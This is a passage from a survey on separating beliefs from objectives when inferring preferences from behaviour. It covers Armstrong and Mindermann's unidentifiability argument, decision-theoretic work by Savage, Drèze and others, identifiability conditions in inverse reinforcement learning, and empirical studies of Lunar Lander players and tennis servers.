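The first three steps form a proof if the computer language has short instructions for these operations. Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth step as a conjecture and argue for it informally. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify, for each person and situation, how much of the price offered for chocolate comes from bias and how much from liking chocolate. People's judgements about such things vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. If those judgements don't follow from the policy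 in any simple way, a program has to include them explicitly.

They also consider a reasonable pair with both signs reversed. Given any reward, the planner $-p$ does what $p$ would do given the negative of that reward. Then $(-p,-R)$ fits whenever $(p,R)$ does, because the two reversals cancel. Under the reversed pair, the woman loves breakdowns and enjoys climbing stairs, but she is so bad at getting what she wants that she acts exactly like someone with the opposite tastes. Reversing the signs takes only a few symbols, so the two pairs are about equally complex.

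### Objections to the simplicity argument

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and everything else takes pages to write, so that the reasonable pair would be the simplest. They exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations like applying a planner or reversing a sign. This seems fair, since nobody could design the special language without already knowing which pair was reasonable. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the theorem applies only to languages that someone has judged acceptable.

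The difference between explanations that are "about equally complex" may also be large enough to be useful. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit gap makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as the other a priori. The real pair might well be the shorter one, since the natural way to write the reversed pair is to write the real one and add minus signs. The result shows that simplicity can't favour either pair by much more than the number of bits those signs take, but not that it is neutral between them.

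A more serious doubt about the fourth step is that the shortest program that reproduces the woman's behaviour may have to represent what she wants and how she pursues it, since that behaviour comes from a brain. If so, a program for the policy would already contain the reasonable pair, and the degenerate pairs would be no simpler, because they include the policy. Showing that human biases are complicated doesn't remove the doubt, since the policy contains the effects of the same biases. Armstrong and Mindermann would answer that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple method for getting from behaviour to a reasonable pair. They call this indicative but not a proof.

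Limiting the observer to the policy is also artificial. Asking the woman what she wants wouldn't help him much, because her answers are part of her policy and an anti-rational planner could produce them too. But he could study how her brain produces her choices, since an agent that wanted nothing would presumably work differently inside from one that compared options. He could also consider what her mind evolved to do. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the idea that many biases were good uses of limited thinking time in our ancestors' conditions. They object that this idea is extremely hard to apply, and that it would require human goals to roughly match what evolution optimizes for, which they don't.

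Evidence about the brain would rule out many pairs, but the observer would still have to classify what he found. If the woman's heart races when she sees the lift, the racing might be part of what she wants to avoid or part of what stops her thinking clearly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that he needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a plausible thing to want. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share some such assumptions. The argument doesn't show that these have to be elaborate. A few might exclude all the absurd pairs and leave only disputes that people have among themselves.

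### How this differs from not knowing her beliefs

An observer who knows that the woman maximises expected reward, but not what she believes, can be badly wrong about what she wants. She assigns a penalty of 4 to the stairs, 1 to riding the lift and 10 to a breakdown. But she would also take the stairs if she enjoyed all three by those amounts and thought breakdowns happened on fewer than 30% of trips. The lift would then be worth less than 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is the value of the stairs.

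The observer can rule out the reversed tastes by finding out what she believes. She thinks the lift breaks down on half its trips. If she had the reversed tastes and were a maximiser, she would value the lift at 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and take it. She takes the stairs, so those aren't her tastes. The observer can also rule out some rewards without knowing her beliefs. If she gave the stairs a penalty of 12 and kept her other penalties the same, she would take the lift whatever she believed about breakdowns, because the lift's penalty can't exceed 11.

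When the planner is unknown, both inferences fail. The woman could know the exact breakdown rate, love breakdowns and take the stairs because she reliably picks the worse option. She could also dislike the stairs more than anything the lift might do and climb them because of some other flaw in her planning. Observing her in more buildings would reveal more of her policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even when the observer knows all of it. The experiments with experts in several environments don't solve this problem, because their methods gained information by assuming that the experts planned well in each environment.

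### Is there a fact about which division is right?

Suppose every choice Mr Smith could ever make fits both a 50% belief in his wife's survival with one set of utilities and a 75% belief with another set. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether there is then a fact about which combination of belief and utilities he actually has.

On a *behaviourist* view, to believe something is to be disposed to choose in certain ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage defined belief this way, taking "she thinks $F$ at least as likely as $E$" to mean that she would be at least as willing to stake a good outcome on $F$ as on $E$. On this view, preferences come first, and probabilities and utilities are numbers we use to summarise them. If two sets of numbers summarise the same preferences, neither is more correct, just as it is equally correct to say that water freezes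 at 0°C or at 32°F. The convention that money has constant utility is then just a choice of scale.

Behaviourists have good reasons to hold this view. It avoids hidden quantities that no choice could give evidence about, and it ascribes to people only beliefs they are prepared to act on, whatever they say they believe. A behaviourist can also accept that telling an assistant like Mr Smith's to correct his beliefs and keep his values has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. On this view, people should choose a scale that suits their purposes instead of looking for the true one.

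*Mentalists* hold that beliefs and desires are real states of mind that together cause choices. Choices are then evidence of beliefs and desires, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, and the patient has a real temperature even if the thermometer is faulty. The election expert clearly has an opinion about who will win, even though her bets conceal it. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek considered someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. She would have no preferences that could reveal her beliefs, but she might still think rain more likely than snow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that there may be no such person, but says that a definition of belief shouldn't rule out the possibility.

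Karni adds a practical argument, using the example of an employer who knows a worker's current preferences exactly and updates them correctly as new information arrives, but is wrong about the worker's initial beliefs. The contract the employer designs then fails to give the worker the intended incentives. A behaviourist can accept this, since the worker's response to the contract is also behaviour. The example shows that bets alone were too narrow a sample of behaviour.

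Mentalists face their own problem, because they have to explain what makes one set of numbers the right one. Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* collects several ways of transforming a probability function. One replaces each probability $p$ with $b = 9p + 1$, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. Someone with these beliefs who ranked acts by the sum of $b \times u - u$ would choose exactly like an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, because $b \times u - u$ equals $9p \times u$. This change looks as harmless as a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the change from 50% to 75% alters how likely Mr Smith thinks survival is compared with death. A mentalist has to explain why only the second difference is real, and can't do so by pointing to choices.

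One reply to Wei Dai raised a more radical possibility, taken from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thinks neuroscientists may discard the concepts of belief and desire, as chemists discarded phlogiston. In that case, neither 50% nor 75% would describe anything in Mr Smith's head.

Baccelli agrees with the mentalists that measuring beliefs is a goal in itself, and argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as what a person would prefer if the chances were different. Mrs Smith's situation shows why someone might want to measure beliefs. She has to decide whether to have the operation, so she wants to know how a surgeon rates her chances, not how much her husband would enjoy money without her. A behaviourist could tell her to ask the surgeon and count his answer as behaviour too. A mentalist would also tell her to ask, but would say that his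 answer could be false.

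## Conditions under which beliefs and objectives can be separated

To separate a person's beliefs from her objectives, an observer needs an assumption in addition to her choices. He can assume that he already knows either her beliefs or her objectives. He can also assume that both stay fixed while something else changes, and learn from how her behaviour responds.

### Assuming the beliefs

An economist who assumes rational expectations counts how often each state follows each action and treats those frequencies as the person's beliefs. In the example with ten states and three actions, this determines all 270 independent transition probabilities. If the assumption is false, the difference between the person's beliefs and the true frequencies distorts the inferred reward, as it did when the observer estimated the cost of the lift ride at 5 instead of 1.

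Economists can test the assumption by asking people what they expect. *Subjective Expectations* does this with smokers' estimates of their own chances of survival, and *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations* (2014) found that such estimates differed in important ways from those based on mortality data.

Choices alone are sometimes enough to reject the assumption that a person's beliefs are correct. According to *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018), if his beliefs are correct, the actual frequency of an event on the occasions when he makes a certain choice must be an average of beliefs that could justify that choice. Suppose a man takes an umbrella only when he thinks the chance of rain is at least 40%. His estimates on the days he takes it must average at least 40%, so if it rains on only 10% of those days, his beliefs are wrong. But to find the 40% threshold from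 his other choices, the observer has to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, the assumption that failed for Mr Smith.

### Assuming the reward for one action

Knowing the beliefs still leaves the observer free to choose the value function $V$. He can remove this freedom if he knows the reward for one action $a_0$ in every state. He then rearranges the earlier formula for the rewards that fit a person's behaviour:

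$$V(s) = r(s,a_0) - \sigma \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a_0)\,V(s').$$

With ten states, these are ten linear equations in ten unknown values, and they have exactly one solution because $\gamma$ is below 1. The policy's 20 independent numbers then determine the other 20 rewards.

If the observer is wrong about the known reward by the same amount in every state, all the rewards he infers are off by that amount, which affects no decision. If his error varies between states, as it did when the economist set the firm's scrap value to zero, the inferred rewards still fit the behaviour but may give wrong predictions about a change such as the 10% entry subsidy. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

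*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) replaces the known reward with restrictions from economic theory, for instance that payoffs always rise with some variable, or that each further increase in the variable raises payoffs by less. These restrictions become polynomial equations and inequalities in the discount factor, and can determine both the discount factor and the payoffs. They can also be tested in a way that a known reward can't, since there may be no discount factor between 0 and 1 that satisfies them all.

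### Assuming the whole objective

Conversely, an observer who knows exactly what a person wants can infer what she believes. Suppose he knows that the woman assigns a penalty of 1 to the ride, 10 to a breakdown and 4 to the stairs. Her choices show that she considers the lift worse than the stairs by 2, so he solves $1 + 10p - 4 = 2$ and finds that she puts the chance of a breakdown at 1/2.

Sport is a good place to try separating beliefs from objectives because the objective is fairly clear. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on where professional tennis players aim their serves. Anderson and colleagues assume that the server wants only to win the game, which they give a value of 1, and infer how he thinks the direction of his serve affects his chances at each score.

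Knowing the objective fully isn't enough to infer beliefs, because choices still supply far fewer numbers than there are beliefs to infer. Anderson and colleagues therefore also had to restrict the form that beliefs could take. If the assumed objective is wrong, the inferred beliefs will be wrong too. Suppose the woman really assigns a penalty of 3 to the ride and expects a breakdown on 30% of trips. Her expected penalty is still 6, so an observer who is sure that she assigns the ride a penalty of only 1 will conclude that she expects breakdowns on half of trips.

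### Watching behaviour as time runs out

Suppose a group of tenants with the same preferences and beliefs have two winters left on their leases. Each winter they can have the boiler serviced, skip the service or stay with relatives. A service is a nuisance now but makes the boiler less likely to be broken the following winter. For simplicity, take $\sigma = 1$ and no discounting.

In the last winter, a service brings the tenants no later benefit. Of those who stay at home with a working boiler and either have it serviced or skip the service, only 12% have it serviced, so a service must be worse than skipping by 2. In the winter before, 38% have it serviced, so a service must be worse by only 0.5. If the nuisance of a service is the same in both winters, the tenants must expect a service in the earlier winter to bring a benefit of 1.5 in the last one.

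That benefit is the reduction in the chance of a broken boiler, multiplied by how much worse a winter is with a broken boiler. To find the second number, the observer assumes that a stay with relatives is worth the same whether or not the boiler at home works. In the last winter, 2.5% of tenants with a working boiler and 50% of those with a broken one go to their relatives, so the difference in value is $\ln(0.5/0.025) \approx 3$. Since 1.5/3 = 0.5, the observer can conclude, without any information about boilers, that the tenants believe a service lowers the chance of a breakdown by 50 percentage points.

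An, Hu and Xiao (2021), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, prove that an economist can recover preferences and subjective beliefs together in models of this general kind. They give an explicit formula for the beliefs in terms of the observed choice probabilities. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), their key restriction for problems with a final period is that payoffs and transition probabilities stay the same over time.

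The observer's answer can be badly wrong if the nuisance of a service or the tenants' beliefs change between winters. Suppose the nuisance rises from 2 to 3 in the last winter because the tenants are busy packing. The observer would see a change of 2.5 between the winters and infer a reduction of 83 percentage points. He would also go wrong if the tenants spent the first winter learning how reliable their boilers were. With three or more winters, he could check whether one set of beliefs explains every change, but he can't do this with only two.

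If there is no final period, An and colleagues have to assume that people have rational expectations about one of the state variables, which is part of the assumption they set out to avoid. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, make a similar compromise for one-off choices by people for whom learning about their options takes effort. With enough variation in the data, an economist can recover people's starting beliefs if they don't differ in ways the data fail to record. If they do, the economist has to assume that those beliefs aren't too far from the truth.

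### Changing the environment

An experimenter can also change what the agent's actions lead to. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) first consider an experimenter who can do this without limit. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on its current state.

The experimenter first uses a knockout tournament to find the state the agent likes best. He pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other, which reveals its preference. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. He then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the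 gamble has a 60% chance of the best state, the other state is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). With 100 states and a precision of 1%, seven experiments for each tournament and seven for the gambles would be enough.

Real experimenters can't do this, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many variants they tried misjudged some square's value by more than 5. They therefore chose each new maze to rule out as much of the remaining range of rewards as possible, and proved that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

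Often an observer can't choose the environments and has to make do with two that already exist. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that this can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues turned their condition into one that is easy to check. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, with one row for each present state. The agent's values $V^1$ and $V^2$ in the two environments have to give the same reward, so for every action

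$$(I - \gamma_1 T^1_a)\,V^1 - (I - \gamma_2 T^2_a)\,V^2 = \sigma\left[\log \pi^2(a \mid \cdot) - \log \pi^1(a \mid \cdot)\right],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The observer stacks these equations for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix on the left has *rank* $2|S| - 1$, which means that it contains that many independent equations.

Take an agent that lives in two rooms and can either stay where it is or try the door. In the first environment the door always opens, and in the second it opens half the time:

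$$T^1_{\text{door}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^2_{\text{door}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Staying always works. With $\gamma = 0.9$ in both environments, the stacked matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & -0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & -0.1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & -0.55 & 0.45 \\ -0.9 & 1 & 0.45 & -0.55 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The remaining ambiguity is whatever the observer can add to the values without changing the left-hand side. He must add the same amounts in both environments to satisfy the first two rows, and the same amount to both rooms to satisfy the last two, so he can add only a constant. The rank is 3, as the condition requires.

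Now let the two states be sun and rain. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, whatever the agent does. The rows for the agent's two actions are then identical and the rank is only 2. The agent's choices can't show whether it prefers sun, because no choice makes sun more likely.

The environments can be identical if the agents differ in patience. Two agents with different discount factors in the rooms with the reliable door would satisfy the condition, because the more patient one gives more weight to where it will end up. The condition is also not hard to meet when actions affect every part of the state. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the necessary rank of 35.

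An observer usually has to estimate the transition matrices, and a small error can change a rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. In the door example, this margin guarantees that the condition holds if the observer knows the chance of the door opening to within about one percentage point. The margin is cautious, because the condition holds for any two different chances.

### The agent has to believe the change

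These methods all assume that the agent knows about the new dynamics. Suppose it prefers the right-hand room, and the experimenter makes the door stick half the time without the agent realising. It behaves exactly as before, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero, and the only solution gives both rooms the same value. The observer concludes that the agent doesn't care which room it is in. He infers instead that it likes trying the door in the left-hand room and staying put in the right-hand one. The rank condition holds and the equations fit perfectly, so more data wouldn't expose the mistake.

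Amin and Singh's gambles have the same weakness. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a given state and a gamble with a true 60% chance of the best state, but thinks the chance is 40%. The given state is worth 0.4 to the agent, but the experimenter records 0.6. Letting the agent practise in each environment first would make it more plausible that it knows the true chances, but the experimenter would still need some evidence of what it had learned.

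### Actions that influence events

In Savage's framework, an agent's acts can't make a state more likely. The economist Jacques Drèze dropped this restriction in his 1958 dissertation. Decision theorists call a situation where acts can change how likely a state is *moral hazard*, and it gives them a way to separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities.

Suppose the surgeons can operate on his wife in the usual way, which he thinks gives her a 1/2 chance of survival, or with a specialist present, which he thinks raises it to 3/4. As before, £1 adds 1 to his utility if she lives and 1/3 if she dies. A promise of £100 if she lives and £300 if she dies adds 100 to his expected utility with either operation, because the prize is worth 100 to him whether she lives or dies. With any other ratio of prizes, the promise would be worth more to him with one operation than with the other.

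The decision theorist can find this ratio without knowing how much he thinks the specialist helps, by offering him two coin tosses. In the first, heads means the usual operation with the promise, and tails means the specialist without it. In the second, heads means the specialist with the promise, and tails means the usual operation without it. He is indifferent between the tosses, so the promise must add the same value for him with either operation. This means that £100 if his wife lives is worth as much to him as £300 if she dies. He was also indifferent between a ticket for £100 if she lives and one for £300 if she dies, so he must think the two outcomes equally likely under the usual operation.

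In general, the available actions must produce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. In Drèze's example, a sailor planning an ocean crossing may meet no storm, a storm that causes minor damage or a storm that breaks his mast. Taking on a crew changes the odds of losing the mast in a storm but not the odds of a storm, so sailing with or without a crew gives only two independent sets of probabilities for three states. If he can also wait for tomorrow's forecast, and the weather office gives the chance of each possible forecast, the forecast makes a third set possible.

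The scan result didn't help with Mr Smith because the decision theorist knew only how much likelier that result was if his wife was going to live than if she was going to die. The sailor's forecasts help because their overall probabilities come from an outside source.

Drèze's method requires that an action doesn't change how much a prize is worth in a given state. Suppose the specialist's fee would leave Mr Smith short of money, so every pound is worth 20% more to him if she is present. The promise that adds the same amount whether or not the specialist is present is now £100 if his wife lives and £600 if she dies. The decision theorist would conclude that he values money a sixth as much if his wife dies, and that he puts her chance of survival under the usual operation at 1/3 instead of 1/2. Drèze accepts that many situations, perhaps most, will not meet the full conditions.

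### Bets on something else

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, keeps ordinary bets but changes what people bet on. In his main example, a neurological illness has paralysed a man, and his wife would value money far more if he recovered. He enters a drug trial that gives him either the drug or a placebo, each with a 50% chance. The *proxy* is which of the two he receives. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he received.

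The decision theorist asks her how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he stays paralysed. Bets can reward accurate answers to both questions. A bet on the first pays only if he recovers, so every pound at stake is worth the same to her, and the second works in the same way. Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. If $x$ is the chance of recovery she expects during the trial, then

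$$0.8x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.5,$$

so $x$ is 0.25. The decision theorist wants the belief she held before the trial, which is the one she would still hold if she learned that he had the placebo. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the chance that he gets it and stays paralysed is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Her original belief in his recovery was therefore 0.05/0.5 = 10%.

In the same example, someone who assumed that money is always worth the same to her would infer from the price she would pay for ordinary insurance that her belief is 90%. Comparing the two figures shows that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he doesn't.

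The method has four conditions:

- Once she knows the outcome, she has no stake in the proxy.
- At least one result of the proxy, here the placebo, would leave her original belief unchanged.
- She accepts the stated probability for the proxy.
- Her beliefs about the proxy differ enough between outcomes. With two outcomes, they only have to be different.

Bets can test the last condition, but only if the first one holds. Whether the other conditions hold is a matter of judgement. A drug with lasting side effects would violate the first condition. If the wife suspects that doctors favour patients like her husband and puts his chance of getting the drug at 60%, the same two answers imply that her original belief was 25%, but the decision theorist will still report 10%.

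Tsakas argues that a decision theorist needs only one convincing proxy and can nearly always build it. She could collect predictions from doctors or AI tools and put a ball in an urn for each one, green for recovery and red for paralysis. She then adds meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. She tells the wife its colour and what proportion of the balls of that colour stand for real predictions. The proxy is whether the drawn ball stands for a real prediction or is meaningless, and a meaningless ball gives the wife no reason to change her mind.

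### People who don't maximise expected utility

Suppose a worker thinks her chance of injury this year is somewhere between 10% and 20%, and judges each insurance policy by the least favourable figure in that range. If an injury would leave her worse off than staying healthy, she uses 20%. If she has so much cover that she would be better off injured, she uses 10%. The most she would pay for extra cover therefore drops sharply at the amount that would leave her equally well off either way. She will buy exactly that amount over a range of premiums, which shows how much money would make up for the injury. Her purchases at other levels of wealth show how the value of extra money when she is injured compares with its value when she is healthy.

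Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* proves that choices identify both probabilities and utilities for many kinds of people who depart from expected utility, provided they are unsure about the relative chances of all the states that matter to them. Under expected utility, choices don't identify both, which Mononen calls a "knife-edge case".

A result that holds in theory for everyone except an exact borderline case can still be of little use close to that case. If the worker's range ran from 14.9% to 15.1%, the drop in her interest would be too small to find in noisy data. There is also a problem if no sum of money would make up for the death of Mr Smith's wife. He then never reaches the point at which his probabilities switch, so his choices look like those of someone with a single probability.

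*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that this approach and Drèze's both succeed because the probabilities depend on the act, as when the sailor's odds change with his crew or the worker's with her cover. If a person's acts involve as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, only one division into beliefs and utilities fits the choices. Influence over events is therefore sufficient but not necessary for separating the two, although earlier writers had thought it was the only way.

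Baccelli doesn't think this result saves the view that choices reveal beliefs. The proof assumes that the value of a prize in a state doesn't vary with the act, and nothing can be identified without that assumption. The problem remains unsolved for people who maximise expected utility, which many consider the rational way to choose. The probabilities recovered from other people may not be pure beliefs either, since the worker's 20% could reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her evidence. Whether an observer can recover someone's beliefs therefore depends on what those beliefs are, which Baccelli calls "an admission of methodological failure".

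### Agents that can be given many goals

People bring their own preferences to every choice, but an engineer can give an artificial agent a known objective and change it as often as needed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proved that if an agent is good at enough different goals, its policy reveals the transition probabilities of its environment.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to know how often the can robot's searches on a low battery end safely. She tells the robot to make 20 such searches and lets it choose between two goals, that at most $k$ of them end safely or that more than $k$ do. The robot must commit to a goal with its first move. If it picks the likelier goal, it will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 11 or less and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 12 or more. The engineer divides 12, where the choice switches, by 20 and gets 0.6, the true probability.

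The robot needn't be perfect. Suppose that, for every goal made up of at most $n$ successive subgoals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then the engineer can recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.24 for goals of ten steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such bound exists for agents that are competent only at immediate goals. These agents need to know which action is most likely to succeed but not how likely it is to succeed, much as the maintenance crew could make both decisions correctly with a range of failure rates.

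The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change. Few real settings meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent at every goal in the class, but testers can only try a sample of those goals.

A more basic objection is that the theorem recovers facts about the environment, which match the agent's beliefs only if those beliefs are correct. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks that nine in ten searches end safely. It will keep choosing "more than $k$" until $k$ reaches 18, so the engineer's method recovers its belief, 0.9. But at $k = 17$ the robot has picked a goal with less than a 1% chance of success, so it is not a competent agent in the theorem's sense and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. To read 0.9 as a belief, the engineer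 has to assume that the robot plans well with whatever model it has.

The word "contain" in the title means only that the probabilities can be worked out from the policy. They could be worked out just as well from a long table of correct moves, so the result doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it decides. An agent with aims of its own may not treat the assigned goal as its whole objective. The engineer then faces the same problem as an observer who wrongly assumes that a tennis player cares only about winning.

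### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | What it identifies | Testable? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match true frequencies | The beliefs; rewards need a further assumption | Yes, with surveys and sometimes with choices |
| The reward for one action is known in every state | All other rewards, if beliefs and the discount factor are known | Not from behaviour in one environment |
| The whole objective is known | Beliefs, within a restricted family | Only through how well the family fits |
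| Payoffs and beliefs stay fixed as time runs out | Both | Partly, if there are enough periods to compare |
| The same reward applies in several environments, and the agent knows how each works | The reward, up to a constant and sometimes a scale | The rank condition is; the agent's knowledge may not be |
| Actions change the odds but not the value of prizes | Probabilities and relative utilities | The change in odds is; the constant value of prizes isn't |
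| The person has no stake in a proxy, accepts its stated odds and would keep her belief after one of its results | Her belief, and from it her relative utilities | No; only the link between proxy and outcome is |
| The person is unsure of the probabilities and doesn't maximise expected utility | A set of probabilities, and utilities in each state | The departure is; the constant value of prizes isn't |
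| An artificial agent is competent at every goal in a large class | The environment's true probabilities | Only on a sample of goals |

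## Studies that estimate beliefs and objectives together

Several research teams have used assumptions like these to estimate what people, simulated agents and firms believe and want. A few compared their estimates with separate evidence about what people believed or perceived. Others showed only that a model that includes mistaken beliefs fits the behaviour better.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

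A Lunar Lander player who fires the engine too late may be underestimating gravity, but we can only conclude this if we know she wants a soft landing. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, therefore start with tasks whose goals they know. They use these tasks to estimate what the player thinks her actions do, and then try to infer what she wants in other tasks.

Reddy and colleagues assume that the player of a flying game chooses actions by softmax and plans with her own beliefs $P_b$ about the game. The rewards are known and differ between tasks, while the beliefs stay the same. An algorithm looks for the beliefs that make the player's actions most likely. They warn that one task isn't enough, because the algorithm may infer that the player believes whatever she does will take her to that task's goal. With several goals, the same beliefs have to explain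 flights in different directions.

The first test of this approach used simulated users with badly wrong beliefs about how their actions moved them around a grid. The estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew. A standard IRL method that assumed the user's beliefs were correct failed to learn the reward in a new task, but succeeded when given the estimated beliefs.

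Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the known goals. They crashed often, and seemed to play as though gravity were weaker than it was. The beliefs that best explained their play were those of someone who thought the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used these beliefs to help the players. When a player chose action $a_h$, the software worked out what she expected to happen and substituted the action whose real effect came closest:

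$$a = \arg\min_{a'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_b(\cdot \mid s,a_h)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a')\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Reddy and colleagues take this success as evidence that the estimated beliefs are accurate, because nobody can observe the players' real beliefs directly. But a player who judged gravity correctly and reacted slowly would also play as if the game were slower. The assistance cut the average flight speed by 30%, and slower flight would probably have helped her too. The experiment compared assisted play only with unassisted play, so its results fit either explanation.

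### What tennis servers believe

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), the study of tennis serves mentioned earlier, also relies on a known goal. It covers ten pairings of elite servers and receivers, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves for each. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If both players are doing as well as they can against each other, and the server mixes all three directions, each direction must give him the same chance of winning. Otherwise he could gain by using the best one more often.

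Anderson and colleagues found large differences between serve directions. They calculated that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by always serving in the best direction for the situation. The calculation assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt, although he eventually would.

To find out why servers miss these opportunities, the researchers assumed that each server cares only about winning, and inferred how likely he must think a serve in each direction is to land in and how likely he must think he is to win the rally if it does. A fully flexible model of one pairing would need 4,536 parameters, so they restricted these probabilities to a pattern with 32. They concluded that servers optimise well given their beliefs, and choose poorly mainly because they misjudge the probabilities.

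The inferred beliefs depend heavily on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. If Nadal is assumed to plan for the whole game when he serves to Federer, his choices imply beliefs under which he would win only 64% of his service games, though he actually won 79%. If he is assumed to think only about the current point, the figure is 81%. So most of his apparent pessimism could be a correction for a wrong assumption about how far ahead he plans. In seven of the ten pairings, the best-fitting model was one in which the server looks no further than the current serve or point.

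The same 32 estimates also have to fit both what happened after each serve and where the server chose to aim. When the actual success rates would make his choices look foolish, the fitting procedure shifts the estimates to make the choices look more sensible. The estimates therefore only partly describe the real outcomes, and may understate how wrong the server is.

Not everyone agrees that servers make such mistakes. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to what the theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference in findings largely to "muscle memory", meaning that a serve may depend on the directions of earlier ones. They could reject equal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten pairings when they allowed for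 muscle memory, but in only two when they left it out.

The researchers found a clear effect of muscle memory on where servers aim, but in most pairings they couldn't detect any effect on whether the serve succeeded. They suggest that receivers anticipate the pattern and cancel its effect. The calculated gains persisted when the researchers redrew the success rates 500 times to allow for estimation error, which supports their conclusion. But they had no separate record of what the servers expected, so if a server also wants to save his shoulder, for example, they may have mistaken that preference for a false belief.

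### When neither the reward nor the beliefs are known

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to estimate three things at once: what an agent wants, how it thinks the world works and how the world really works. They choose all three to make the recorded actions and their results as likely as possible:

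$$\max_{r,\,P_b,\,P}\; \sum_t \Big[\log \pi_{r,P_b}(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The reward and the agent's beliefs appear only in the first term, and the real probabilities appear only in the second. We therefore can't learn anything about the agent's beliefs from what happened after each action unless we assume some connection between beliefs and reality. Without that assumption, many combinations of beliefs and rewards fit the actions equally well, as they did for the woman who takes the stairs.

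In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed the strongest possible connection between the agent's beliefs and the true odds, which is that the beliefs are exactly right. A simulated traveller crosses a map made from a satellite image. A step succeeds 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in the forest. The traveller rarely enters the forest, so there are few records of what happens there. But because it is assumed to know the odds, its detours are evidence that the forest is hard to cross. Using this evidence, the method needed far fewer demonstrations for good estimates than methods that estimated the odds from recorded steps alone. Its estimates of the reward and the odds also worked better on a new map.

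The equations allow for false beliefs, but the experiments show only that correct beliefs make an agent's choices informative about the world. Reddy and colleagues tested a variant of the method on their simulated users, whose beliefs were wrong, without giving it the goals. It did better than chance but much worse than their own method, which had learned the users' beliefs from tasks with known goals. They report that their own algorithm also usually fails to find the right beliefs when the training goals are unknown.

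### Ratings of a robot that people misunderstand

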